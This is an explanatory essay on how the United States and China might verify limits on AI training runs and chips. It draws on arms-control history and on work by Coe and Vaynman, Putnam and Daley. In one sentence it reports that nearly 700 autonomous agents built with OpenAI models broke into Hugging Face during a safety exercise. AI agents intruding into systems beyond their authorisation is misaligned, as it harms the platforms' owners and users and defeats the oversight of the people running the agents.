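# Verifying limits on dangerous AI programmes in divided or distrustful states

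## What would be verified, and where do talks on AI limits stand?

Verification means collecting and weighing evidence to decide whether a party is keeping an agreement. Collecting the evidence is called monitoring, and it can rely on satellites, sensors, records or visiting inspectors. States developed most of the practice in arms control, where rivals accept limits on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and each wants to know that the other is complying. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because a state that holds back a dangerous AI programme gives its rival a chance to get ahead and will want evidence that the rival is holding back too.

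The main case is the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. As of December 2026, they have a dialogue on AI risks and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has publicly accepted a limit that the other can verify. If they ever do, each will be both an inspected state and an inspecting state, which examines the other's activity itself or through a joint body.

### What a limit could cover

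A modern AI model is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it with an enormous computation that changes those numbers until the model performs well. This computation runs on specialised chips, usually thousands of them in one data centre. A computation that produces a model or substantially improves one is called a training run. After training, developers test the model, release it and run it for users. Running a finished model is called inference.

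Negotiators could place a limit at several points along this path. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart covers chips, training runs and tests. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a stake in showing that a halt is verifiable, because it holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The American and Chinese leaders have also recently discussed military use of AI.

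- **Chips held.** Each state declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind, and MIRI thinks they could start almost immediately with existing technology. A chip count gives the most that a state could compute. It leaves open what the state actually computes.
- **Training runs.** The parties forbid runs above a certain size, or require each other to announce them. Evidence could come from logs of chip activity, from power draw and network traffic, or from repeating a sample of the logged work on machines that both sides trust.
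- **Tests before release.** Each state lets outsiders examine its models for dangerous abilities. The examiners need to know that the model in front of them is the one in use, since a cheat could hand over a weaker one. MIRI also concedes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.
- **Military use.** The parties agree, for instance, that a human must take part in any decision to use force. What matters here happens inside a command post or a piece of software, where no satellite can observe it.

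Proposals usually focus on training runs, which are usually measured by the amount of computation they use, or "compute". Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, calls a limit on training compute the most straightforward of the verifiable limits. One reason is that the most capable models tend to come from the largest runs. The other is that a large run needs thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain, along with power, cooling and fast connections between the chips, so the installation is hard to hide. It also produces evidence during the run, before anyone has a finished model to use or copy.

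Checks on chips and checks on training runs belong together because the number of chips limits how much training a state can do in a given time. The computation in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed in actual use, times the running time. For illustration, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a developer uses 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 300 days. An inspecting state that knows its partner's full stock of chips can therefore work out the most that the partner could train in a given time, and a cheat with a small hidden stock would need longer to complete a large run. The weak point is that the inspecting state may not know about every chip.

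### Three separate difficulties

The first difficulty is that a state expects its partner to cheat. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides had to agree on a number of on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive verification.

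A state may also be willing to keep the limit but still fear inspection. To confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size, inspectors might ask for the chip inventory, the network layout and records of how busy the machines were. Daley notes that they could also learn from these records how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. This transparency-security trade-off can prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want.

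The government that signs an agreement may also be divided, or someone else may control the programme. US departments disagreed over chip controls in November 2026. Three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the Commerce Department's rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had faulted Commerce for leaving a chip-related company off a trade blacklist. Bessent, who also leads US relations with China, said that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. A foreign negotiator would still want to know which department's policy would remain in force after the meeting.

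Even a united government can lack control over AI development. Private companies build the leading American models. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could promise in good faith to warn its rival of an incident and then fail to do so because nobody had reported it.

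### An example agreement

Daley's essay contains a reference case concrete enough to test all of this against. In this case, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a compute threshold unless it declares the run in advance and lets the other side monitor it. The threshold is a specified amount of computation on the chips that the agreement covers.

In outline, national law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If it found a discrepancy, it would request managed access, an inspection under agreed restrictions that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree beforehand what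 counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

Such an agreement sets no caps, so either state may train as large a model as it likes if it announces this first. Daley chose this weaker agreement because it requires less of the parties, but he acknowledges that it still assumes both states care more about avoiding surprise than about surprising the other. That is plausible if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leading state has no reason to sign, and better monitoring technology would not give it one. The case also leaves out every other country, although a real agreement would need the cooperation of those that host relevant chips and cloud services.

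If the monitoring worked, the inspecting state would learn that a declared run took place where its partner said it would and used about as much computation as declared. Its evidence that no undeclared run above the threshold was under way elsewhere would be weaker, because it would depend on the accuracy of the chip inventory. It would not learn what the resulting model can do, whether it is safe or how anyone uses it. The monitoring would also miss runs just under the threshold, as well as large runs deliberately split among many small data centres, unless the monitors found a way to add the pieces together.

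Compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. One reason is that training methods become more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given result halves every year. A model that took 10^26 operations when the parties signed would take an eighth of that three years later, and a developer could then train it without declaring anything. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more ordinary commercial work under monitoring and expose more to inspectors. The other reason is that developers can get new abilities out of an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, with no new training run to declare. MIRI describes training compute as useful but imperfect, and Daley describes it as defensible in the near term but not permanent. Neither gives a measured rate of decline, which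 negotiators would need to decide how often to revise the threshold.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Bessent discussed AI with his Chinese counterpart in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism. Expectations for the summit were low. Trump posted on the day of the talks that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

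The visit nevertheless produced two commitments, which each government published in its own words. The White House published its version in a fact sheet, which Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

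| | White House fact sheet (from Stan) | Chinese government's text (from Xinhua) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | Bilateral, for "AI incidents" |
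| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |
| Vocabulary | Both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | No such agreement among the eight points |

The two versions match in substance. Their disagreement over the name is minor for a dialogue, though a treaty would need one agreed description of what it limits. A more important gap, which Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither the Chinese text nor the American one, as Stan and Berkowitz report it, restricts chips, training runs or models, or provides for inspection. The channel concerns events that have already gone wrong, while Daley's rule, the example agreement, would require notice before a run begins. Michael Kratsios, the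 White House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel. Testing is the only item on the agenda that concerns something that could be verified, though exchanging good practice falls short of letting the other side run tests.

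Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military decisions, but his account leaves the exact scope uncertain. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first wording would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks the two countries to guard against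 AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no reference to military decisions.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). For AI, there is only Bessent's recollection of a conversation. That gives a verifier little to work with, because the parties have to agree on what they promised before anyone can check compliance.

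Trump himself went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, two months after saying that he wanted none. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The remark may begin a negotiation on limits, or it could equally be a loose description of the existing dialogue.

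It is also unclear whether the dialogue's own November exchange took place. VOA had expected it around or during the APEC summit, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there, but by late November neither government appears to have announced a separate session. The leaders' next opportunity for talks is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

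## Why do states refuse inspection of limits they would like to have?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle is a transparency-security trade-off, in which the access needed to verify a limit can also make the inspected state easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. They conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states agree to so few limits on arms. If inspectors could enter any building at any time, a rival could not arm in secret, so neither side would need to trust the other and both would save the cost of an arms race.

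### The two conditions for an agreement

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman describe a bargaining game between two states, one of which could build a new weapon. The other could respond by attacking, backing a coup or arming in turn, all of which would be costly. In each period, the second state either takes one of these steps or offers a division of whatever the two dispute. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to work on the weapon in secret. Secret work succeeds only some of the time, and each failed attempt gives the second state a chance to notice.

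Without an agreement the first state arms and both sides pay for it. An agreement saves these costs, and the second state can use the saving to reward the first for holding back. The first state then has something to lose, and it keeps to the limit if

L × [s + d × (1 − s)] ≥ s × G − c

- s is the chance that secret work succeeds in one period.
- d is the chance that monitoring reveals work that has not yet succeeded.
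- L is the most the cheat can lose when the agreement ends, which is the saving the agreement creates.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the finished weapon than after punishment.
- c is the cost of one period's work.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The agreement ends either because monitoring exposes the work or because the work succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain. (The full version also discounts later payoffs.)

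In a hypothetical case where s is 10%, c is 1, G is 65 and L is 10, the expected gain is 0.1 × 65 − 1, or 5.5. The expected loss reaches 5.5 when d is 50%, so monitoring has to catch at least half of the unfinished attempts.

The second condition concerns the safety of the inspected state. Monitoring at level d gives the inspecting state information, and it may do better by using that information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. Call the value of that option A(d). Call B the value that the inspected state could secure by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and T the total value of lasting peace to both. The agreement can hold only if

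A(d) + B ≤ T

If the sum is larger than T, no division of the benefits keeps both states in. Continuing the hypothetical case, let T be 100 and B be 35, so that A(d) can be at most 65. If inspections reveal little beyond compliance, A(d) might not reach 65 until d is 80%, and any level of monitoring between 50% and 80% supports an agreement. If inspectors have to walk through command posts and air-defence sites, A(d) might reach 65 when d is only 30%. Monitoring that catches half of all attempts is then unsafe for the inspected state, and monitoring that is safe catches too few. The two states make no agreement, although both would prefer one. (The example holds L and G fixed. In the full model they also shift once an attack on an open state becomes attractive.)

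The root problem is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Two further results matter for the United States and China. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the game to two states that can both arm and inspect, and find that a severe trade-off for either one is enough to rule out an agreement. They also find that a state without an agreement keeps inspectors out even when it is not arming, because its rival already assumes it is. It refuses in order to protect its position in a conflict, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

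The terms of the limit also affect how much monitoring it needs. A state able to build nuclear weapons gains less from secretly adding to a permitted hundred than from secretly building its first, so a ban requires closer monitoring than a cap. By the same reasoning, Daley's rule on declaring training runs should need less monitoring than a ban on them, because a state could train the same model openly after giving notice and would gain only secrecy by cheating.

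In their model, Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never falsely implicates an honest state. This assumption fits AI less well, because ambiguous records from a data centre could produce many false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would, because honest states would then be punished anyway.

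### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Allied inspectors had dealt with this problem in defeated Germany, and even the French, who wanted strict controls, admitted that the inspections worked.

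Britain nevertheless refused such inspections at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". This evidence supports Coe and Vaynman's model but does not fit it exactly. One of Britain's main fears was that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would see how little it was worth. A state may therefore want to hide its weakness from friends as well as enemies.

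American officials recognised the same trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspection would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and US officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants either. The SALT I agreements of 1972 avoided the problem by limiting silos and submarines, which satellites could count.

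Satellites alone could not verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the missiles were small and mobile. American officials first demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections and included measures to protect unrelated secrets. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding disorganisation, and that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening it much.

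Officials' own words support the theory better than outcomes alone would, though few internal Soviet papers are available. Other causes also mattered. For example, the 1964 freeze would have locked the Soviet Union into a numerical disadvantage, which was reason enough to reject it. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings, the third of which is Iraq, account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, not the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains.

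### Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections. Over the next seven years the inspectors found and supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks, missiles and equipment for making nuclear weapons.

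Inspectors in Iraq faced persistent concealment. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme, which came to light, according to Coe and Vaynman, only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family quarrel. Afterwards, the US government had little reason to think satellites and spies would be enough on their own.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect the regime's internal security. They rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found plenty of evidence for this motive and none for the view, later held by many analysts, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal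 security. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved this office or Saddam's palaces, where he lived and which were large enough to hide weapons work.

The regime's fear had a real basis. The United States was running a covert campaign to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A neutral inspectorate can in principle solve the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. But the inspected state has to believe that the inspectorate can keep everything else from its member states, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that.

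In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special terms for inspecting eight presidential sites in Iraq. Iraq promised access, and senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, whose first visits took place that spring. The diplomats could observe how the inspectors behaved but could not control what the inspectors learned. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that nobody can demonstrate what an inspector remembers, even if the host confiscates the inspector's notes.

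Cooperation collapsed later in the year. The inspectors left in December, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included units that guarded both the weapons programmes and Saddam, which must have strengthened his view that openness was dangerous.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new UN body, as the United States threatened to invade, and entered a presidential palace early the next month. They had found no evidence of revived weapons programmes when the invasion began in March 2003.

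Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible. The second is harder to accept, because Iraq did open its palaces in 2002–03, once refusal had become more dangerous than inspection, and the invasion still went ahead. Perhaps the access came too late. By then, senior American officials had spent years interpreting Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might be protecting itself.

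### Which technologies are easier to inspect

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the parties want to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapon technologies on two variables. One is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between the two. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access.

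The other variable is how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector examining a widely used technology is likely to see other secrets nearby, or learn about other systems that rely on the same parts. Cheap technologies tend to spread further and so become more embedded.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
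| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: almost no limits, and none with adequate verification |

Long-range missiles moved into the easiest group during the Cold War. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the military and civilian programmes used the same rockets and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's account, which credits better satellites for the success of SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped, and their effects are hard to separate in this case.

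Limits on biotechnology are hard to verify because some of the agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses, and because the industry supplies many parts of the economy. States banned biological weapons, but the convention has serious verification problems. In the early 1990s, the United States turned down routine inspections of Russian biodefence sites, even after learning of a huge secret Soviet programme. It did so mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

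Nuclear technology shows that a poor rating on one variable need not prevent inspection. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so outside observation is not enough. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from other activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union, but raised no wider military risk. West Germany also benefited from inspections because they could reassure Moscow that the country was not building a bomb.

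Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves and placed only five in the worst group, which they call the "dead zone", so the pattern is suggestive but may not always hold.

### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors, and they did not rate data centres. If an agreement limits military AI, a data centre would score badly on their first variable, which is how easily military use can be distinguished from civilian use. The building and its power supply may be easy to see, but the same chips can train a customer-service model or a targeting system. The operator can switch between them by loading different software, which is much faster than converting a factory from airliners to bombers.

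A compute threshold avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to every large training run, so inspectors do not need to know what the model is for. They still have to distinguish one large run from several small ones, or from a finished model serving millions of users, even though all of these can keep a site equally busy. A limit on compute is therefore easier to check than a limit on military use, but harder than a limit on missile silos.

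Data centres vary more from site to site in how embedded they are. A commercial cloud centre may rent the same machines to banks, hospitals and government agencies, and an inspector's records could expose all of these customers' secrets, so it belongs in the dead zone. A cluster built only for training large models is closer to a nuclear plant because fewer outsiders' secrets pass through it, but it still contains the developer's most valuable secrets, including the model itself and its training methods. If a defence ministry trained its models there, the site would be back in the dead zone.

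Vaynman and Volpe expect that distinguishing military from civilian AI systems will require access to the systems' inner workings, and that states will refuse this access because the same technology supports so much else. They propose regulating what states do with AI instead, since other states can sometimes observe the effects. However, those states could respond only after the damage was done. The forecast is about military applications, so it leaves open whether two states could monitor the size of training runs.

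### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can hurt as well as help, because analysis that catches more cheating from the same evidence also reveals more secrets. Suppose an operator hands over a month of power readings. A simple check might confirm only that the site was busy. A better one might show when a training run began, but also how often the hardware failed and how efficiently the developer used its chips.

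Better monitoring tools can remove the room for agreement between two states. In a hypothetical example, the data that changes hands is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. With older tools, the inspecting state needs 40 units to detect cheating and the inspected state can safely release 60, so they can agree on any amount in between. With better tools, the inspecting state needs only 30, but the safe amount falls to 20, so no amount is acceptable to both. If the safe amount had fallen only to 50, the range for agreement would have been as wide as before. The argument therefore depends on whether the safe amount falls faster than the amount needed, and I know of no measurement of either for AI data centres.

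 Vaynman's 2021 article gives reasons to expect trouble, though it offers no numbers.

Vaynman separates monitoring that a state can do without permission from monitoring that needs its rival's consent. Small satellites make agreements more likely because they collect more evidence without giving inspectors any new access. AI can help in the same way by searching satellite images faster than human analysts can. But she expects AI to make agreement harder when it is used in cooperative inspections. The inspected state used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide. If its rival can use AI to combine a harmless-looking detail with many other sources, the inspected state can no longer judge which details are safe to reveal.

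AI may also help a state hide violations. Vaynman describes small physical changes that make software misidentify an object, as well as fabricated satellite images. If these methods work, the inspecting state needs more access to reach the same confidence. She wrote in 2021 that either detection or deception could be ahead at any time, which gives a cautious government reason to demand more evidence.

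One response is to filter the data before the inspecting state receives it. A device might take in detailed records and release only whether a declared run stayed within its declared size. Even good analysis can extract little from a single yes or no. This works when the parties can specify the question in advance and the answer is not itself a secret. The inspected state must also be able to confirm what the device collects and releases, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Old, well-understood equipment makes this easier, because neither side has to reveal its best technology to explain how the equipment works.

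Filtering helps much less when the fact that states must disclose is itself sensitive. Vaynman's example is a treaty that requires states to reveal the locations of their military bases, which also gives the other side a list of targets. A full inventory of AI chips and their locations poses the same problem. Removing the addresses would protect the sites, but inspectors could then not visit them to check the count.

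Undeclared sites are also difficult to search for, because inspectors looking for a hidden data centre do not know in advance which records matter and cannot reduce the search to one fixed question. A yes or no about one run reveals little, but years of answers about every site could show how a state's computing capacity is growing. A filter protects the inspected state only from disclosure, so the inspecting state still needs assurance that the records entering the filter are genuine.

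None of this helps if a state does not want the limit. Daley argues that a state expecting a decisive lead has little reason to join an agreement. This seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, who find that even a decisive new weapon need not prevent an agreement if monitoring is perfect and reveals no other secrets. But their model assumes that the rival can always offer concessions that make restraint worthwhile, and that if the concessions stop, the state that held back can resume work with the same chance of success as before. A state leading in AI may doubt both assumptions. It may think that no concession would match a permanent advantage, and it may fear that its rival will catch up while it waits.

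## Does political division at home prevent a verified agreement?

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor with one set of goals. But a leader may want a limit that the legislature, the armed forces or a ministry would block. These divisions can prevent an agreement or help to produce one, depending largely on what the factions disagree about and whether the country's politics is stuck or changing.

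### Terms that both capitals will accept

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a negotiator must bargain with the other state and win approval at home. Putnam calls this approval ratification. The term covers both the two-thirds vote by which the US Senate approves treaties and the cooperation of any agency, company or army whose refusal would stop the agreement from taking effect. Dictatorships and semi-democracies have ratification too. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

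A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would pass at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two states can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how many data-centre visits a year American inspectors may make in China. China's leaders would accept up to 12, and the two sides usually settle halfway between their limits. The number they agree on then depends on how many visits Congress insists on.

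| Fewest visits Congress would accept | Terms both sides could accept | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 to 12 | 9 visits |
| 10 | 10 to 12 | 11 visits |
| 15 | None | No agreement |

When Congress raises its minimum from 6 visits to 10, the American negotiator can truthfully say that 9 would never pass, and gets two more visits. When Congress raises it to 15, the talks fail, even though the president and China's leaders would both have been content with 9. American negotiators used this kind of pressure in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

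A hardline legislature also makes the president's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes breaking a promise by choice from failing to get it approved at home, which he calls involuntary defection. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart, and a government may pretend it was unable to keep a promise it never meant to keep. Even if monitoring detects an undeclared training run, the inspecting state still has to work out whether the leader ordered it or someone else disobeyed the leader, as can happen when a government does not control the programme.

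### How division can help

In 1978 the leaders of the main Western economies met in Bonn and agreed that West Germany would spend more, Japan would aim for faster growth, and the United States would let its oil prices rise to the world level. Each policy already had supporters inside the government concerned, but they were too weak to win on their own, and foreign demands gave them an argument. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder. Putnam reports that the governments carried out nearly all of these measures, and he doubts they would have done so without the summit.

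Division can also give a negotiator more possible agreements to choose from. Putnam's arithmetic applies easily to monitoring. Suppose 100 legislators must approve a way of checking data centres. Of these, 45 would accept visits by foreign inspectors but would rather have no agreement than foreign sensors, 45 would accept sensors but not visits, and 10 would accept either. Visits and sensors would each pass with 55 votes, so the negotiator could offer whichever the other state prefers. In a more united legislature, where 90 would accept only visits and 10 would accept either, sensors would get 10 votes and the negotiator could offer only visits.

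Putnam expects political division at home to help arms control less often than economic policy. Nobody at home complains that a treaty cuts the enemy's missiles too much, so the factions mostly disagree about how hard to push before settling, and the hawks only raise the risk of failure. Verification may be an exception, because a state that wins the right to inspect its rival must usually accept inspection in return. Officials who fear cheating want more access, while those who guard secrets want less. A negotiator may be able to find terms in between that neither group would have proposed.

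Putnam's article offers a framework with examples, and he concedes that a metaphor is not yet a theory. It also begins by assuming that negotiators have no policy preferences of their own, which was untrue of the leaders at Bonn. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam War talks to challenge his framework.

### When politics is changing

Surprisingly, political upheaval at home appears to improve the prospects for agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that arms control becomes more likely when a domestic change, such as a new leader or mass unrest, makes a state's future policy uncertain. She calls this domestic political volatility.

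In this argument, whether a state wants a verified agreement depends on what it believes about its rival. If it is almost sure that the rival will show restraint, the two can rely on an informal understanding and do without the burden of monitoring. No agreement looks worthwhile if it is almost sure that the rival will cheat. A political upheaval in the rival state weakens either belief, even if it does not persuade anyone that an enemy has become a friend.

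Vaynman describes two paths to a monitored agreement, hedging and risking. States that used to cooperate informally hedge by writing down their understanding and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected deception take a risk on an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring, such as inspections.

A hypothetical example shows why the same increase in doubt leads to different agreements. Suppose that, if its rival is honest, a state gains 10 from informal restraint, 9 from a lightly monitored agreement and 6 from an intrusive one. The gains shrink with more monitoring because inspections are expensive and reveal secrets. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20, 11 or 4 respectively, because better monitoring detects the cheating sooner. The table gives the average result of each choice, compared with having no restraint.

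| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | **8.5** | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | **5.0** | 4.0 |
| 55% | −6.5 | −2.0 | **0.5** |
| 90% | −17.0 | −9.0 | −3.0 |

If a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat rises from 5% to 20%, light monitoring becomes its best choice (hedging). At 90%, every kind of agreement is worse than none. If the estimate falls from there to 55%, an intrusive agreement becomes just worthwhile (risking), although the state still thinks its rival is more likely to cheat than not.

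To test the theory, Vaynman (2014), in the dissertation *Enemies in Agreement*, collected agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and recorded what information each required the parties to share. The book counts about 225 agreements since 1713, under a broad definition that takes in demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated states. The statistical analysis compares pairs of states in volatile and stable conditions, using two measures of volatility:

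- a change of national leader or of the cabinet
- demonstrations, riots or strikes

After controlling for other causes of arms control, Vaynman found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely. The effect on monitoring depended on the earlier relationship between the two states, as the theory predicts. The dissertation's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Since agreements are rare, even a large relative effect could leave one unlikely. If a pair of rivals had a 1% chance of an agreement in a given year, doubling it would raise it only to 2%.

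The evidence also has other possible explanations. An economic crisis can cause protests and, separately, make an arms race harder to afford. The end of a war can lead to both a new government and a demilitarised zone. A cabinet reshuffle counts as change even if nobody abroad thinks it matters. A treaty with many members creates agreements between many pairs of states at once, so those pairs are not independent evidence. The tests concern whether states signed agreements, so they provide little evidence about whether the agreements lasted.

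Putnam and Vaynman can both be right, because standing division and volatility are different conditions. A legislature where the same third of members blocks every treaty is divided but predictable. A new leader may have full control of the government and still leave foreigners unsure what comes next. Standing division affects whether anyone at home can approve an agreement, and volatility matters to the rival's judgement of whether one is worth trying. In *The politics of peace*, Clary found a similar pattern in rivalries between states. Economic crises gave leaders a reason to conciliate a rival, but the effect was weaker when others in the government could veto the leader's policy.

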